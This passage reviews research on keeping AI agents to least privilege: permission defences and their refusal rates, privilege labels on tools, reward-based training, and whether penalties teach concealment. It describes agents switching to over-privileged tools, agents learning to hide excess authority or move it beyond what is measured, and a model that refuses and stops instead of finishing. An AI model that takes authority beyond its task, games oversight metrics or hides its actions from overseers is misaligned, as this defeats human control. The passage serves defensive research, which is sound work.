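Strict rules can stop an agent from doing its job. Sharma and colleagues ran the 97 tasks with and without each defence. They also counted how often each one refused legitimate calls, meaning calls that fit some workable order of the task's steps. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions:

| Defence | Unnecessary calls allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate calls refused | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it |
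|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 5.4% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 32.3% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 13.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 29.4% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3% to 2.5% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

The first four defences left similar amounts of access open, and the differences are too small to rank them reliably. But they had very different effects on task completion. AC4A lowered the completion rate by 35 percentage points, while Progent didn't lower it at all. Progent refused some legitimate calls, but the agent could probably reach the same result another way. When a smaller model wrote its rules, Progent lowered the completion rate by 5.2 points.

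Auto mode left much more open and refused very little. This is partly by design, since it blocks actions that look destructive or reach outside the user's declared environment, and an unnecessary read of the user's own files does neither. Sharma and colleagues could also test it only on calls its agent agreed to make.

Updating the rules during a task reduces the unnecessary calls they allow. Once the agent has found the right payment, for example, the rules no longer need to allow access to the others. When Sharma and colleagues froze Progent's first set of rules, the unnecessary calls it allowed rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of required calls it let through hardly changed.

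Limiting an agent's access also takes up the user's time with permission prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a user who, tired of prompts, chooses "Always Allow" for a file-search tool while working in a sales folder. The tool can then search the user's home folder too, without asking again. The paper's system offers choices with limits, such as reading only within the parent folder. A minimal variant of the agent's plan could supply similar choices. If the agent requests the whole data warehouse, the prompt could also offer access to just the sales table for one hour.

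### Showing agents each tool's privilege

An agent choosing among several tools may not know which one carries the most authority. In the October 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, Parkinson and colleagues labelled every tool in ToolPrivBench with a note such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10".

Any extra text might change an agent's choices, so the experiment included a control in which the notes gave a typical response time instead. Two other conditions told the agent in writing to follow least privilege, one with the labels and one without. Nothing forced the agent to follow the instruction or the labels.

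The privilege labels reduced over-privileged choices on all eight models except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started at only 1.5%. The reductions came from the content of the labels, since the response times didn't reduce these choices on any model and raised them by 12.1 percentage points on DeepSeek-v3.2.

Parkinson and colleagues recorded whether the agent chose a broad tool first, whether it used one before trying every narrow tool, and whether it used one at all. The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

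| Text added | Broad tool first | Broad tool before trying every narrow one | Broad tool at any point | Task finished with narrow tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 4.8% | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 2.2% | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 0.9% | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 0.4% | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

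The labels halved the benchmark's usual measure (the second column of figures), but the agent still used a broad tool in nearly three quarters of scenarios. Those later switches were also unnecessary, because every narrow tool fails once and then works. In one scenario, where the agent had to publish an article, it tried one narrow tool without labels and then switched to a broad one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools before switching to the same broad one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool and published the article. The instruction includes advice to retry, which the labels lack, and this probably explains much of its advantage.

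Parkinson and colleagues also ran three smaller models without any tool failures. In those runs, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios. When tools failed, it moved to a broad tool too early in 56.6% of scenarios, an increase of 48.5 points. The increase was 34.2 points with the labels and 25.9 with the instruction, so both reduced the effect of tool failures but did not eliminate it.

A low rate can also mean that the agent didn't finish its task. Labels reduced Llama 3.1 8B's premature use of broad tools from 12.9% to 3.9%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 82.0% to 45.2%, because it often called tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is a safe way to fail, but it would leave the company in the sales example without a report.

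Labels don't have to be exact. In a smaller test, replacing 30% of them with random numbers preserved most of the effect. Deliberately false labels are more dangerous, since an attacker could use them to make a powerful tool look harmless. Labels should therefore come from a source that the agent's inputs can't alter.

### Training agents to prefer narrow tools

Yang and colleagues, who built ToolPrivBench, also trained three small models to avoid broad tools. They began with 1,994 worked examples in which a larger model compared the tools' permissions and kept to narrow tools after temporary errors. The small models then practised on 1,199 other requests and received a score for each attempt:

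| What the model did | Score |
|---|---|
| Finished the task with narrow tools only | 1 |
| Tried every narrow tool before using a broad one | 0.3 |
| Used a broad tool sooner | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

Yang and colleagues also made small adjustments for length and efficiency. When they tried practice alone on one model, its scores fell to nearly zero, so the worked examples were necessary for at least that model.

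After training, Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged scenarios fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Of the two models with 4 billion parameters, the version that reasons at length ended at 18.9% and the other at 39.7%. General ability changed little. Qwen3-8B lost 0.3 points on a broad knowledge test, and the largest loss on any test was 3.3 points, by one of the smaller models on tool selection.

The practice requests were new but followed the benchmark's pattern, in which narrow tools fail once and then work, so the models may have learned to expect it. As with the labels, part of the improvement could also be delay, because the measure doesn't count broad tools that the agent uses after trying every narrow one. But the scores do favour avoiding broad tools altogether.

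Tu and Tu trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a wider range of work. Their 1,500 tasks included reading files, changing code, recovering from errors and ignoring planted instructions, and the model ran real commands in an isolated environment. Each task came with an envelope for the authority vector described earlier, so the training system could calculate the excess of every attempt. The model made eight attempts at each task, with the reward

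R = 0.60S + 0.20E − 0.20P − 0.05U + 0.10H − 0.75B − 0.05F₁ − 0.12F₂

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| S | Task success |
| E | Sufficient evidence for the answer |
| P | Excess authority, with an added penalty for secrets |
| U | Too many actions, or repeated ones |
| H | Correctly referring the task to a person |
| B | Severity of any action that the system blocked |
| F₁ | Malformed or unsupported actions |
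| F₂ | Reading something forbidden |

A successful attempt with full evidence and no excess scores 0.80. The same attempt with P = 1 scores 0.60, and one that gathers the evidence but fails scores 0.20. A model therefore has no incentive to do nothing, which avoids the "inaction trap" of training on a penalty alone. However, a model that knows only an overreaching way to succeed still gains by using it, unless the system blocks a severe action along the way (B = 1). In that case, the penalty for blocked actions lowers the score to 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15.

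Tu and Tu then tested the model in 2,896 attempts at 500 tasks it hadn't trained on. They counted an attempt as a *safe success* if the model finished the task, had enough evidence, left everything in the required state and took no excess authority.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| Success with excess authority | 4.56% | 0.79% |
| All successes | 68.9% | 99.3% |

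The number of successes with excess fell from 132 to 23. But of the 34-point rise in safe success, about 30 points came from the model finishing more tasks and only about 4 from it taking less.

The table also shows results from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test of 206 tasks, the safe success rate rose from 61.7% before training to 97.6% for the chosen run, and to 86.0% and 86.3% for the other two. Tu and Tu used this test to choose the run, and its tasks are among the 500, so the final figures probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. All the tasks were synthetic, with clear boundaries that ordinary office work often lacks.

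The restraint carried over poorly to a different kind of choice. On ToolPrivBench, the trained model was over-privileged in 45.0% of scenarios, compared with 45.2% before training. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them ToolPrivBench-style tasks about temporary failures and tempting shortcuts, and the rate fell to 38.1%. A company that wants an agent to take less should therefore train it on situations like the company's own, including failures.

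### Written norms

Training can also make a written rule more effective. When Tu and Tu instructed the untrained model to follow least privilege, its rate on ToolPrivBench fell by 4.0 percentage points. After both rounds of training, the same instruction reduced the rate by 11.4 points, from 38.1% to 26.7%.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, is a much broader written norm. It mostly explains the reasons for acting in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Hiding a permanent credential from an overseer would plainly conflict with that.

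General norms also have to guide small choices, such as which of two tools to use to read a calendar. Parkinson and colleagues gave eight models a short instruction to use the minimum permissions and, after a failure, to try again at the same level first. The instruction raised the share of tasks finished with narrow tools alone on seven of the models. A developer who relies on a general norm should probably add concrete instructions like this one.

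### Whether penalties teach concealment

An agent that loses reward for visible excess might learn to hide the excess instead of taking less. The risk is clear if the penalty applies to the agent's written reasoning, because the agent can leave a sentence out of its reasoning without changing what it does. Anyone who judged the agent by its reasoning would then think it had improved.

Tu and Tu's penalty depends on the agent's commands and their observed effects, and it also covers blocked attempts. Describing a plan more innocently doesn't reduce the penalty, so to lower it the agent has to take less or find a gain that the system doesn't measure.

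One unmeasured gain is the recommendation, described earlier, that the sales director send the agent all forecasting questions. Training could encourage this recommendation even if the agent isn't deliberately hiding anything, because attempts with unmeasured gains keep their full reward.

A penalty on actions can also affect the reasoning indirectly, because reinforcement learning changes how likely the model is to repeat what it wrote during an attempt, which normally includes the reasoning that led to a penalised action. Yang and colleagues' worked examples shape the reasoning directly by showing the model how to compare permissions in writing. If a model trained this way writes that it chose the narrower tool to limit its access, this is weak evidence of its actual reason.

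Surapani and colleagues argue that the final decision on each call should stay outside the model, because training rewards only a stand-in for what people want, and agents can learn to satisfy that measure while defeating its purpose. They would use training as a first filter to reduce bad requests, and separate software to enforce the limits. Tu and Tu also say that their method doesn't replace permission checks.

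Developers can check whether training has only moved an agent's excess elsewhere by keeping some measurements out of training. For example, they could train on the six authority scores and keep the earlier comparison of identical copies of a system for testing. If the scores improve but the agent leaves just as many unexplained accounts, files and processes, it has learned to avoid the measurement rather than to take less.
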